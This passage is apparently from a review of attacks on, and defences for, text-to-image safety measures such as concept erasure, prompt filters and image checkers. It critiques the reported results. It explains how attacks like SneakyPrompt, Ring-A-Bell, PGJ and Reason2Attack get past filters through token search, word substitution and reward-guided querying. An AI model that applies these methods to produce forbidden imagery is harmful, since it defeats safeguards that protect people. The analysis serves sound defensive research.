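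Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that Ring-A-Bell fails on Flux is too broad. On the unerased model, it raised the share of prompts that produced violent images from 65.53% to 75.74% (from 154 prompts to 178). It produced similar gains against Ablating Concepts and both versions of ESD, but little or no gain against the other four methods. Most of the erased models still produced violence for more than half of the original prompts, so these results are better evidence of Ring-A-Bell's ability to strengthen a request than of its ability to undo erasure.

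UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded for every nudity prompt on unerased Flux and for 64% to 98% of them on the erased versions. These rates probably overstate how well it works. Jiang and colleagues report that its images on Flux were often distorted and that NudeNet still flagged many of the distorted images as nude, but they give no corrected rate.

The results for art styles come from a style classifier instead of NudeNet. After Ablating Concepts had removed Picasso's style, none of the 50 original prompts produced an image classified as a Picasso. P4D succeeded for 58% of the prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk for 74%. Against EraseAnything, the rates were only 8% and 10%. Gradient attacks can therefore bring back an erased concept on Flux, but their success depends heavily on the erasure method.

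Jiang and colleagues say that optimising one prompt on Flux takes more than 20 minutes, or at least 36 hours for all 109 nudity prompts. They attribute this to the size of T5's embeddings. However, UnlearnDiffAtk had already taken that long on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though on a different GPU. The search also chooses a few tokens rather than adjusting T5's million output numbers directly, and T5's vocabulary of 32,100 entries is smaller than CLIP's. Much of the time is probably spent computing gradients through much larger networks, since Flux has 12 billion parameters.

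The ReFlux method fine-tunes 3.57 MB of the model's weights to restore the erased concept, so its results don't show what someone could achieve by typing a prompt.

### Old attack prompts on new models

An attacker can also reuse prompts made for an older model. Farashah and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux with published prompts from three attacks. They then repeated the test after applying their own erasure method, TEA, which edits only the text encoders. The table gives the share of images that each detector classified as sexual or nude.

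| Model and detector | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, NudeNet | 43.30% | 37.97% | 47.11% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with TEA, NudeNet | 5.40% | 6.33% | 10.74% |
| Flux, NudeNet | 67.90% | 72.15% | 58.68% |
| Flux, LlavaGuard | 11.50% | 46.84% | 20.66% |
| Flux with TEA, NudeNet | 12.20% | 48.10% | 13.22% |
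| Flux with TEA, LlavaGuard | 0.30% | 16.46% | 0.83% |

The old prompts clearly worked less often on the new models, but only the MMA-Diffusion column allows a direct comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the other prompt sets appear to differ in size between the old and new models. The Ring-A-Bell percentages are consistent with 107 prompts on the old model and 79 on the new ones, and the P4D percentages with 272 and 121. Stable Diffusion 3.5 may also draw less nudity whatever the prompt, which was not tested with plain requests for nudity. If so, the new encoders would explain only part of the drop in success rates.

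The choice of detector made an even larger difference. On unerased Flux, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the MMA-Diffusion images, while LlavaGuard, a model that classifies the safety of a whole image, flagged 11.50% of them. Among the images that NudeNet flagged after erasure, Farashah and colleagues found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They suggest that Flux's sharper, more realistic skin may trigger the detector. LlavaGuard may miss some nudity, so the true rates could lie between the two. Jiang and colleagues used NudeNet with the same threshold that Farashah and colleagues used for Ring-A-Bell and P4D, which is another reason to doubt the 100% figure for UnlearnDiffAtk.

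Even by LlavaGuard's count, Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced nudity in nearly half of the images from unerased Flux, more than either of the other two attacks. This may be because Ring-A-Bell's prompts often keep explicit words, which T5 can represent as well as CLIP. The result is further evidence against a general failure on Flux. It also reverses the order in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, where an adapted Ring-A-Bell search did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on Flux.

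*FlowErase-RL* reports lower figures for a faster version of Flux, but it defines "attack success rate" differently, as the number of exposed body parts detected after erasure as a share of the number before. On the plain I2P prompts, ESD reduced the count from 602 to 419, which gives 69.60%. With Ring-A-Bell's 16-token prompts, 41.36% of the detections remained. The two percentages have different starting counts, so the lower one doesn't mean that Ring-A-Bell produced less nudity than the plain prompts.

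There is even less evidence on gradient attacks against Stable Diffusion 3. Farashah and colleagues reused existing prompts for version 3.5 instead of optimising new ones. Jiang and colleagues show only example pictures for Stable Diffusion 3, and those come from ReFlux.

### Erasure built for Flux

Erasure methods designed for Stable Diffusion often edit its cross-attention layers, which Flux doesn't have. Looking for another place to intervene, Fan and colleagues found that the attention weights for a word's tokens in Flux still show where the corresponding object appears in the picture. Setting those weights to zero removed a football, but adding a few letters to the word brought it back. The misspelling splits into different tokens, so the edit no longer applies, but the model still draws the object. An attacker therefore doesn't need an optimised prompt to defeat this simple form of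 erasure.

EraseAnything++ instead trains a small set of additional weights. It uses ESD's formula with velocity in place of noise and adds a penalty on the attention given to the tokens of the concept being erased. During training, the program shuffles the words of each prompt so that the model doesn't learn to suppress a particular position. The program also has to protect unrelated concepts, which Fan and colleagues chose with GPT-4o because they couldn't reliably identify them with T5. If the model's output for these concepts changes by more than a set tolerance, the program gives more weight to preserving them.

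On the full I2P set, EraseAnything++ reduced NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts from 605 to 182. UCE reduced them to 173 but damaged ordinary images much more, raising their FID relative to real photographs from 21.32 to 30.71. EraseAnything++ raised it only to 21.67.

Fan and colleagues' method resisted attacks less well. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded for 68.80% of prompts and Ring-A-Bell for 22.93%, or 30.27% with three configurations. Fan and colleagues say that their method had the lowest success rate under every attack, but their results show this only for UnlearnDiffAtk. Ring-A-Bell succeeded for 11.01% of prompts against one version of ESD. The method's lead under UnlearnDiffAtk was about two prompts out of 109, and the comparison leaves out ConceptPrune, for which Jiang and colleagues had reported a lower rate of 64.22%.

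The improvement over the original EraseAnything is also uncertain. Fan and colleagues give that method a rate of 71.55% under UnlearnDiffAtk, while Jiang and colleagues reported 82.57%. The lower figure may be a copying error, because most of the other UnlearnDiffAtk figures in the two studies are identical and 71.55% is the rate Jiang and colleagues gave for a different attack, Reason2Attack. If so, the new version improved on the old one by nearly 14 percentage points instead of three.

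### Language models as encoders and generators

Some newer image models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image, use a full language model as their text encoder. No published study appears to have tested Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk or MMA-Diffusion on such a model. Tests of concept erasure on these models are also scarce. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 erasure methods and the models for which their developers tested or adapted them. Six cover Flux and two cover Stable Diffusion 3, but the list includes no model with a language-model encoder.

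The results for T5 don't show how well these attacks would work when the text encoder is a language model. A language model's embeddings also depend on context, which could make a word-by-word search harder. But some of these models have public weights, so an attacker could still compute gradients through them, with more computation.

Researchers have tested other kinds of attack on recent commercial systems. *TYPO* (2026) uses text dense with instructions and reports success rates above 90% on four of these systems, including GPT-Image-2 and Qwen-Image-2. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) tests hand-written prompts on Gemini and Qwen, but compares these prompts with Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Neither study shows whether optimised tokens work on the newer systems.

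The same gap exists for image generators built into chat models. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested 15 models that handle both text and images and found that nearly all were more vulnerable when asked to produce an image than when asked to produce text. It tested harmful requests in general, not optimised tokens.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five open image generators based on language models, using 1,184 ordinary unsafe prompts with all external safeguards switched off. On a set of long descriptive prompts, 28.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, versus 30.0% to 61.3% for the language-model generators.

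Part of this difference came from failed images. On 50 complicated prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images 80.0% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the language-model generators. The safety classifier labeled nearly all of the damaged images safe. Replacing the unsafe words with harmless ones barely changed the rate of damaged images, so the model was failing to follow the prompts rather than refusing them. With prompts translated into Chinese, both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 had an unsafe-image rate of zero because their images were damaged or unrelated to the text. A low success rate for gibberish tokens on a new model could have the same cause, so a test would need to count damaged images separately.

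## Which defences stop optimised tokens

### Gibberish and perplexity checks

Most optimised prompts are gibberish, so the cheapest defence is to reject text that doesn't look like language. One way to measure this is perplexity. A language model estimates the probability $p$ of each token given the tokens before it, and for a prompt with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

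If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. If the three words of "garden tee dimple" have probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/10,000 and 1/100,000, the perplexity is 10,000.

In *Erased but Exploitable*, Ring-A-Bell's prompts had a mean perplexity of 4,736, compared with 505 for the original I2P prompts. A separate gibberish detector flagged all the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but also 51% of the originals. Many people write image prompts as strings of subjects, artists and style words, which don't read like sentences either.

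False alarms at that rate would make the detector hard to use. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prompts are attacks, and the detector flags the rest at the same rate as the I2P prompts. It would flag the 20 attacks and about 500 other prompts, so only about 4% of the blocked prompts would be attacks. The detector flagged the I2P prompts for their style, so it would probably flag harmless prompts in the same style too. An operator might not mind blocking some of the I2P prompts themselves, because this test used the 200 that had most often produced nudity.

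A perplexity limit is also hard to transfer between systems. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues report a perplexity of 2,587 for I2P, five times the figure above, perhaps because they used a different language model or more of the prompts. Their own risky prompts, polished by GPT-4o, scored only 86.

Attacks that keep the original prompt are harder to detect this way. Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/50, and UnlearnDiffAtk adds five with a probability of 1/100,000. The perplexity rises only from 50 to about 230, well below the I2P average. Scoring short stretches of the prompt separately would expose the five tokens, but would probably also flag unusual names more often. An attacker who knows about the check can have a language model write the prompt instead. The gibberish detector flagged only 26% of such prompts, about half the rate for the originals.

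### Trained text filters

A trained classifier can look for forbidden meaning instead of odd grammar. For *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small language models (67 to 125 million parameters) on about 250,000 prompts and descriptions. About 60% were safe, and the unsafe ones came from sources such as image captions, parents' guides to films and abusive Wikipedia comments. Some versions first removed punctuation, numbers and web addresses from the text and standardised capital letters.

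The table shows four of the ten versions. The attack prompts came from MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt.

| Version | Text cleaned | Safe prompts blocked | MMA-Diffusion missed | SneakyPrompt missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Never | 45% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Small | In use only | 2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Medium | In use only | 0% | 1% | 20.1% |
| Large | In training and use | 4% | 0% | 3.8% |

One of these figures must be wrong. The medium version, which El Khader and colleagues chose for their main comparison with other filters, has a published F1 score of 0.95 on the MMA-Diffusion test. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, so if this version blocked no safe prompts, it missed about 9.5% of the attacks, not 1%.

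The low false-alarm rates may also overstate how well DiffGuard works. Llama 3, a language model, wrote the safe prompts for these tests as fluent sentences, while MMA-Diffusion's prompts are mostly word fragments, so a classifier could do well by telling fluent text from broken text. On a more varied collection, including real users' image prompts and forum posts, the versions with some cleaning blocked 4.5% to 13.6% of safe prompts and missed 0.5% to 6.1% of unsafe ones. El Khader and colleagues tested only existing attack prompts, so they didn't measure how well DiffGuard would hold up against a search designed to get past it.

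Other tests support the result for MMA-Diffusion. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack often defeated a keyword filter but did worst against a trained text classifier. A classifier that catches one attack may still miss another.

### Reading the prompt embedding

A separate text classifier may interpret a prompt differently from the image model. Two defences from 2024 partly avoid this problem by starting from the image model's own prompt embedding.

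*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) kept a list of banned concepts but compared embeddings instead of words. The rest of a prompt can hide a banned concept from this comparison. In the toy encoder, "garden tee dimple" is at (1.1, 0.95), and its cosine similarity with "golf ball", at (0, 1), is only 0.65. Without "garden", the other two words add up to (0.1, 0.95), and the similarity rises to 0.99.

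Latent Guard therefore trains a small layer to give more weight to the relevant tokens. The layer uses cross-attention, with queries from the listed concept and keys and values from the prompt. It produces a vector $h_c$ for each concept $c$ and a vector $h_{p,c}$ for the prompt, weighted for that concept. The service blocks the prompt if, for any concept on the list,

$$1-\cos(h_c,h_{p,c})<\gamma,$$

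where $\gamma$ is a threshold that the operator sets.

The layer was trained on pairs of prompts from a language model, which wrote prompts containing a banned concept and then rewrote each one without it. For golf balls, a pair might be "a dog chases a golf ball" and "a dog chases a stick". Training moves the first prompt's vector towards the concept's vector and moves the second prompt's vector away from it. Ring-A-Bell finds its concept direction from the same kind of pairs, so the defence relies on much the same difference that the attack tries to reproduce.

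Liu and colleagues trained Latent Guard on 578 concepts and kept another 145 for testing. In one group of test prompts, they replaced the concept's name with tokens optimised to match the embedding of the original prompt. An operator can add to the list of blocked concepts without retraining, but unlisted concepts can still get through. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes Latent Guard as effective against ordinary and adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion.

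*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead turns the embedding back into readable text. The team, some of whom had also developed MMA-Diffusion, added cross-attention to a language model and trained it to reconstruct captions from their embeddings. The captions came from an unfiltered collection, so the model also learned to describe forbidden content, and the training needed no attack prompts.

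For "garden tee dimple", the reconstruction might be "a golf ball in a garden". GuardT2I then checks the reconstruction for listed words and measures how closely it matches what the user typed. This prompt would fail both checks. An ordinary prompt should come back almost unchanged, but an unusual one that the language model reconstructs badly could cause a false alarm. The checks run alongside image generation, so they don't slow normal requests, and they can stop generation early.

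Yang and colleagues compared GuardT2I with other filters using AUROC, the measure on which 100% is perfect and 50% is chance.

| Filter | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | I2P, sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.02% | 99.35% | 95.68% | 91.93% |
| Microsoft Azure | 90.66% | 99.42% | 81.90% | 55.04% |
| AWS Comprehend | 97.33% | 98.76% | 91.51% | 69.67% |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 97.78% | 64.34% | 57.97% | 66.98% |
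| Detoxify | 79.27% | 96.27% | 82.22% | 54.63% |
| GuardT2I | 98.86% | 99.91% | 98.36% | 93.05% |

NSFW-text-classifier, apparently the text classifier in the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests, separated MMA-Diffusion's prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly but did little better than chance on P4D's. OpenAI's filter had the opposite weakness. It probably did well on Ring-A-Bell's prompts because many of them keep explicit words. GuardT2I did well on all four sets, as one would expect if the attacks differ in wording but produce similar embeddings. However, AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many harmless prompts a filter would block at a particular setting.

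### Attackers who know about the check

Yang and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of GuardT2I. These attackers need a prompt whose embedding carries the forbidden concept, but which GuardT2I reconstructs as text that contains no listed words and resembles what was typed. These aims conflict, and the prompts that got past GuardT2I tended to produce much poorer images.

*SafeGuider* (2025), which describes another check on the prompt embedding, reports a similar conflict. In one test, the attackers adapted MMA-Diffusion to find prompts that would both generate the forbidden image and evade the check. This rarely succeeded, because evading the check required removing the meaning that the prompt needed to generate the image. Another attack added up to nine extra end markers to the prompt, a trick borrowed from attacks on language models, but it also failed.

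The attackers got past the check by changing the end marker's embedding directly, but they could not turn the altered embedding back into a prompt. The check therefore protects a service that accepts only typed text, but there is less evidence that it protects one that lets users supply their own embeddings.

The conflict may also be weaker than these results suggest. If a check relies mainly on the end marker's vector, an attacker could try to make that vector look harmless while keeping the concept in the word and padding vectors, which Stable Diffusion also uses.

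### Erasure trained against attacks

AdvUnlearn, RECE, Receler and STEREO include a form of attack in the erasure process, so that the edit also covers inputs other than the concept's name.

The principle is easiest to see in a simple version that combines the losses of UnlearnDiffAtk and ESD. The inner search holds the edited weights $\theta$ fixed and looks for the input $\hat{c}$ that best brings the concept back:

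$$\hat{c}=\arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The outer update then holds $\hat{c}$ fixed and changes the weights, using the original model $\theta^*$ and the concept's name $c$ to set the target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\hat{c},t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

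In the earlier golf ball example, ESD trained the model to predict −0.1 for "golf ball" where the original predicted 0.5. Suppose the inner search finds a vector for which the edited model still predicts 0.45. The outer update then trains the model to predict −0.1 for that vector too, so the next search has to find a different one.

Each round blocks more embeddings that restore the erased concept, but it can also damage related concepts. The vector that restores a golf ball may lie close to the embeddings for tennis balls or lawns. Developers therefore usually add a second loss term that penalises changes in the model's predictions for other prompts.

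In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO, which uses adversarial training, resisted attacks much better than UCE, which doesn't, but it did more damage to the model's ability to generate unrelated concepts.

RECE allows a closer comparison because it extends UCE. It calculates an embedding that would restore the concept in the edited layers, edits the weights again to block that embedding, and repeats. In the same tests, this reduced the success of optimised tokens by nearly three quarters, but that of learned vectors by less than a fifth. RECE evidently blocked some inputs without removing much of the model's ability to draw the concept.

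Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on image quality in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. They applied each method to four kinds of harmful content at once and used ordinary risky prompts, not optimised ones. The table gives their results for violence. A higher CLIP score means images match harmless prompts better, and a lower FID means less change in the images.

| Model | Violent prompts that succeeded | CLIP score | FID |
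|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.2% | 30.97 | – |
| UCE | 37.5% | 29.65 | 16.60 |
| RECE | 20.0% | 28.35 | 23.05 |

RECE let through about half as many prompts as UCE, but its CLIP score fell about twice as far below the original model's. When Zhang and colleagues used RECE against copyrighted or political content, training collapsed and left the model unusable.

Training against attacks doesn't always help. *Erased but Exploitable* reports a 2026 re-test in which UnlearnDiffAtk had full access to each edited model. The attack succeeded more often on Receler, which is trained against attacks, than on ESD or UCE, and least often on MACE, which doesn't use this kind of training.

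Receler preserved image quality. On the original I2P prompts, its average aesthetic score was 0.458, slightly above the unprotected model's 0.447, while MACE scored 0.381. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, MACE also reduced the CLIP score from 30.97 to 25.08, so its better resistance came with a considerable loss of quality.

### Checks on the finished picture

Misspellings, missing keywords and unusual embeddings give an attacker no direct advantage against a checker that examines only the finished picture. If "golf ball" and "garden tee dimple" produced exactly the same picture, the checker would block both or neither.

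The prompt still determines which images the checker receives, and some are harder to classify than others. Stable Diffusion's own checker, for example, missed a larger share of the explicit images generated from Ring-A-Bell's prompts than of those from the original prompts. A checker also can't detect content its developers never covered.

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues compared text and image filters on ordinary risky prompts. The table shows the share of these prompts that still produced a risky image on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

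| Filter | Explicit sexual content | Bloody content | Drug crimes | Cartoon characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 67.6% | 74.1% | 82.6% |
| Keyword list | 2.1% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Text classifier | 1.3% | 26.1% | 2.8% | 58.8% |
| CLIP-based image detector | 17.2% | 67.0% | 72.6% | 82.3% |
| Q16 image detector | 83.4% | 18.0% | 24.7% | 79.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 11.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

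Each image detector worked for some categories and barely worked for others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to identify in prompts than in images. But they compiled the keyword list specifically for the benchmark's categories, which gave it an advantage over detectors built for other purposes, and the prompts weren't written to avoid those keywords. In their attack tests, MMA-Diffusion often got past the keyword list, but the image filters were weaker overall.

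All of the prompts in the table were risky, so the results don't measure false alarms. A filter that blocked everything would score 0% in every column.

### Repairing a picture instead of blocking it

An attacker learns from a refusal that the last prompt failed, and attacks such as SneakyPrompt use this to choose the next prompt. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, try to withhold that signal by returning an edited picture instead of a refusal.

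Their system first compares the prompt's embedding with stored embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts. It uses the 11 nearest neighbours in each group, because a single match can mislead. If the prompt seems unsafe, the model generates a provisional picture that the user never sees. The system then adds noise to one patch of the picture's latent at a time and measures the effect on the picture's similarity $S$ to the harmful concept. If $x$ is the original picture and $x_{ij}$ the picture after a change to patch $(i,j)$, the patch's score is

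$$\Delta_{ij}=\max\{0,\;S(x)-S(x_{ij})\}.$$

Suppose a picture of a golf ball on a lawn has a similarity of 0.30 to "golf ball". Disturbing the patch that contains the ball lowers this to 0.22, so that patch scores 0.08. Disturbing a patch of grass has no effect, so that patch scores zero. The system blurs the high-scoring patches and leaves the rest unchanged.

On four sets of prompts, Disciplined Diffusion removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet counted in the unprotected model's images. ESD removed 63.9% to 85.3%, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker removed about 71% to 75%. Disciplined Diffusion had little effect on images generated from harmless captions, which had an average CLIP score of 24.45, compared with 24.56 for the original model. However, a few badly blurred pictures might barely change this average.

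In the same study, Stable Diffusion's checker still flagged 14% to 20% of outputs from the adversarial prompts as harmful at the chosen setting. This could happen if the blur hides individual body parts from NudeNet without making the whole scene look safe. The study also gives two removal rates, 99.5% and 92.8%, for what seems to be the same test.

It is even harder to explain why a version that blocked every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the nudity, when the system reportedly flagged about 99% of those prompts. A blocked prompt produces no picture, so the removal rate should have been close to 99%.

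Zhang and colleagues reused SneakyPrompt's existing prompts instead of running a new search against their own system, so they did not test whether hiding refusals hinders an attacker. A search may not need refusals. The attack in *Erased but Exploitable*, for example, learns by scoring the pictures it gets back, and a blurred patch would get a low score.

Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, intervene before the picture is finished. A classifier called the auditor examines the partly denoised image during the last two steps, when objects are clear enough to recognise. If it finds nudity or violence, a second model redraws the affected area in five different ways. The system accepts a repair only if its utility $u_i$ is above zero:

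$$u_i=\max(0,\,S_i-S_0-\delta)\cdot\mathbf{1}[P_i\ge\tau_P]\cdot\mathbf{1}[F_i\ge\tau_F]\cdot B_i.$$

Here $S_i$ is the safety score after the repair, $S_0$ is the score before it, and $\delta$ is a small margin. $P_i$ measures visual quality, $F_i$ measures how well the picture still matches the prompt, and $B_i$ is the auditor's confidence that the repair worked. Each bracket with a $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the score meets its minimum threshold and zero otherwise.

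If every repair has a utility of zero, GuardPaint keeps the original picture. For example, a repair might raise the safety score from 0.4 to 0.9 but have a quality of 0.35, when the minimum is 0.40. The system rejects it, and if the other four repairs also fail, the user gets the unsafe picture. A repair that removes what the user asked for may also score badly on prompt match ($F_i$), which can cause the same problem. An operator who cares most about safety would want to block the picture in these cases.

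Dhoot and colleagues took the attack success rates without GuardPaint from an existing benchmark and compared them with their own results. The table gives the rates they discuss. In the DACA attack, a language model rewrites the prompt.

| Model and attack | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
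| SDXL, MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| Flux, SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| Flux, MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |

GuardPaint stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only about 15% of SneakyPrompt's on Flux. Dhoot and colleagues describe the SDXL result as near zero, although three quarters of those attacks still worked. The starting success rates were also very low, whereas MMA-Diffusion reported 44.8% on SDXL for single images. Because the two columns come from different studies, differences in set-up may explain some of the smaller improvements.

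The auditor detected 78% of the nude images and 89% of the violent images in a test set, and classified 97% of the safe images correctly. If its misses were independent, an attacker who generated five nude images would have a 71% chance of getting at least one past it. An image check therefore works better with a limit on repeated attempts.

Each audited step that needs a repair also adds about seven or eight seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 20 seconds on Flux. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the auditor's design could look for images it fails to flag, and they leave this threat unresolved.

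### How much protection several layers add

Two safeguards together stop more attacks than either alone, but the gain is smaller when they miss the same ones. Together, ESD and the safety checker let through 9.47% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, less than the roughly 12% expected if they had missed attacks independently, so their misses overlapped little.

The filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* overlapped much more on bloody content. If the four filters had made independent mistakes, only about 1% of the prompts would have produced a bloody image that passed all of them. The actual share was 11.2%, barely below the 11.6% for the keyword list alone. Q16 stopped nearly three quarters of the successful prompts on its own, but almost none of those the keyword list had missed. Prompts without an obvious word for blood may also produce images in which the blood is harder to see.

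Commercial services combine layers too, though outsiders know little about how well those layers work. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that DALL·E 3 used word lists, a language model that processed the prompt and a classifier for the finished image. Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai appeared to use word lists. Later that year, El Khader and colleagues knew of no public documentation explaining how the filters in Midjourney or DALL·E worked. Without such documentation, outsiders can measure how often a service blocks an attack, but they can't tell which layer stopped it or whether the other layers would have done so.

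## Automation and cost compared with replacing words

In 2022, a program could search a vocabulary for tokens without supervision, but replacing a sensitive word with a harmless one seemed to need a person's judgement. Researchers have since automated word replacement as well, first with reinforcement learning and then with language models, and one method now takes less than six seconds per prompt.

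### From hand-written prompts to SneakyPrompt

In 2022, Rando and colleagues handwrote prompts that exploited weaknesses in Stable Diffusion's safety checker by surrounding a sensitive subject with harmless detail. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) tested the published examples in *SneakyPrompt*. These prompts got past the checker 33.30% of the time on the first try and 23.51% of the time over five repeats, and none worked on DALL·E 2.

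SneakyPrompt, an attack by Yang, Hui and colleagues, replaces only the sensitive words in a prompt. The attacker needs query access to the target and a local copy of some CLIP text encoder. The program first checks the prompt against a list of sensitive words. If nothing matches, it deletes each word in turn and picks the one whose removal most lowers a text classifier's score. It then replaces each sensitive word with three tokens from CLIP's vocabulary. Limiting tokens to ten characters leaves 29,127 choices for each position, or about 25 trillion combinations for each replaced word.

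A small neural network proposes the tokens and learns from the target's responses. If $I$ is the returned image, $P$ the original prompt, $q$ the number of queries so far and $Q$ the maximum number, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\cos(I,P) & \text{if the filter accepts the prompt and image,}\\ -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if it blocks them.}\end{cases}$$

CLIP supplies the embeddings used to compare the image with the text. Suppose a filter forbids golf balls and the limit is 60 queries. A refusal on query 30 gives a reward of −0.05. A replacement that passes the filter might score 0.15 if it produces a tulip and 0.28 if it produces a golf ball. The search stops when the score reaches 0.26.

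The revised version of *SneakyPrompt* (2023) reports the results in the table. The last column gives the success rate when the researchers reused a successful prompt.

| Filter | Success | Average queries | Success on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
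| Text classifier | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

A text filter returns the same result for the same prompt, but an image filter's result may vary because each generation starts from different noise and produces a different picture.

The first version of the study defines the success rate as the number of successful prompts divided by the number of queries, while the revised version divides by the number of prompts. Both versions report the same percentages, but only the revised definition fits them, because an attack that needs 9.51 queries on average can't succeed on 100% of its queries.

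Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of queries, which matters when a service charges for each image or monitors for repeated attempts. A brute-force search over the same tokens needed an average of 1,094 queries against Stable Diffusion's checker. A greedy search needed 189 but succeeded for only 78.21% of prompts.

SneakyPrompt depends less on a matching text encoder than Ring-A-Bell or JPA does. It needed 9.60 queries with the target model's own encoder and 9.51 with a different one, although using the matching encoder produced images closer to the original request. This is probably because SneakyPrompt scores the images the target returns, so it can correct for differences between the encoders.

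The attack falls between symbol injection and vocabulary substitution. Its replacements are often invented words, and *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) classes it as a token-level attack whose unnatural text is easier to detect. When limited to the 10,000 most common English words, it still got past Stable Diffusion's checker every time, but it used 12.65 queries instead of 9.51. Its success rate against the text classifier fell from 78.84% to 73.61%. A check for invented words therefore offers little protection, although replacing one word with three unrelated English words can still make an odd sentence.

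### Language models choose the words

The Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), which Deng and Chen published in 2023, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt. The model splits a forbidden scene into separate, harmless-looking descriptions of its parts. For a golf ball on a lawn, it might describe a small sphere, then the pattern on its surface, then the grass.

This makes DACA's prompts long. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, found that some were over 1,000 tokens, exceeding the input limits of two of the six image models they tested. Only 30% of the prompts got through on DALL·E 2 and 2% on Tencent's Hunyuan, compared with at least 82% on each of the other four.

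Huang and colleagues' own attack, Perception-Guided Jailbreak (PGJ), keeps the sentence and replaces the sensitive word with a phrase for something that looks similar but means something else. If $\delta$ is the original word and $\theta$ its replacement, the two should satisfy

$$\mathrm{Sim}(\mathcal{P}(\delta),\mathcal{P}(\theta))\approx 1,\qquad \mathrm{Sim}(\mathcal{S}(\delta),\mathcal{S}(\theta))\ll 1,$$

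where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for how people perceive the thing in a picture and $\mathcal{S}$ for the meaning of the text. A round white mint, for example, could pass for a golf ball at a distance, though the words have little in common. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion do the reverse and look for text whose embedding is close to that of the forbidden concept. A defence that looks for the concept in the prompt embedding may therefore have more trouble with PGJ. On the other hand, the picture may really show a mint, so whether the attack has succeeded can depend on what viewers think they see.

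The program asks a language model to find the sensitive words and suggest replacements, without calculating either similarity itself. When Huang and colleagues first tried this, the language model suggested words with similar spellings, so they had to explain what they meant by visual similarity. After that, new prompts needed no manual work or queries to the image model.

In *Reason2Attack*, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model for the task instead of relying on instructions. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to remove its ethical restrictions. For the first stage of training, they used a knowledge graph, a database of related concepts, to find terms connected with each sensitive word. They had a language model explain each connection and write prompts based on it, then turned the prompts that worked into 400 examples of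 step-by-step reasoning.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on 2,490 other prompts. The model wrote eight candidates for each one. A candidate earned 0.2 for being short enough, 0.8 for passing the filters and up to 1 for producing an image that matched the text. A short candidate that the filters blocked scored 0.2, one that passed but produced an image with a similarity of only 0.15 scored 1.15, and a complete success scored 2.

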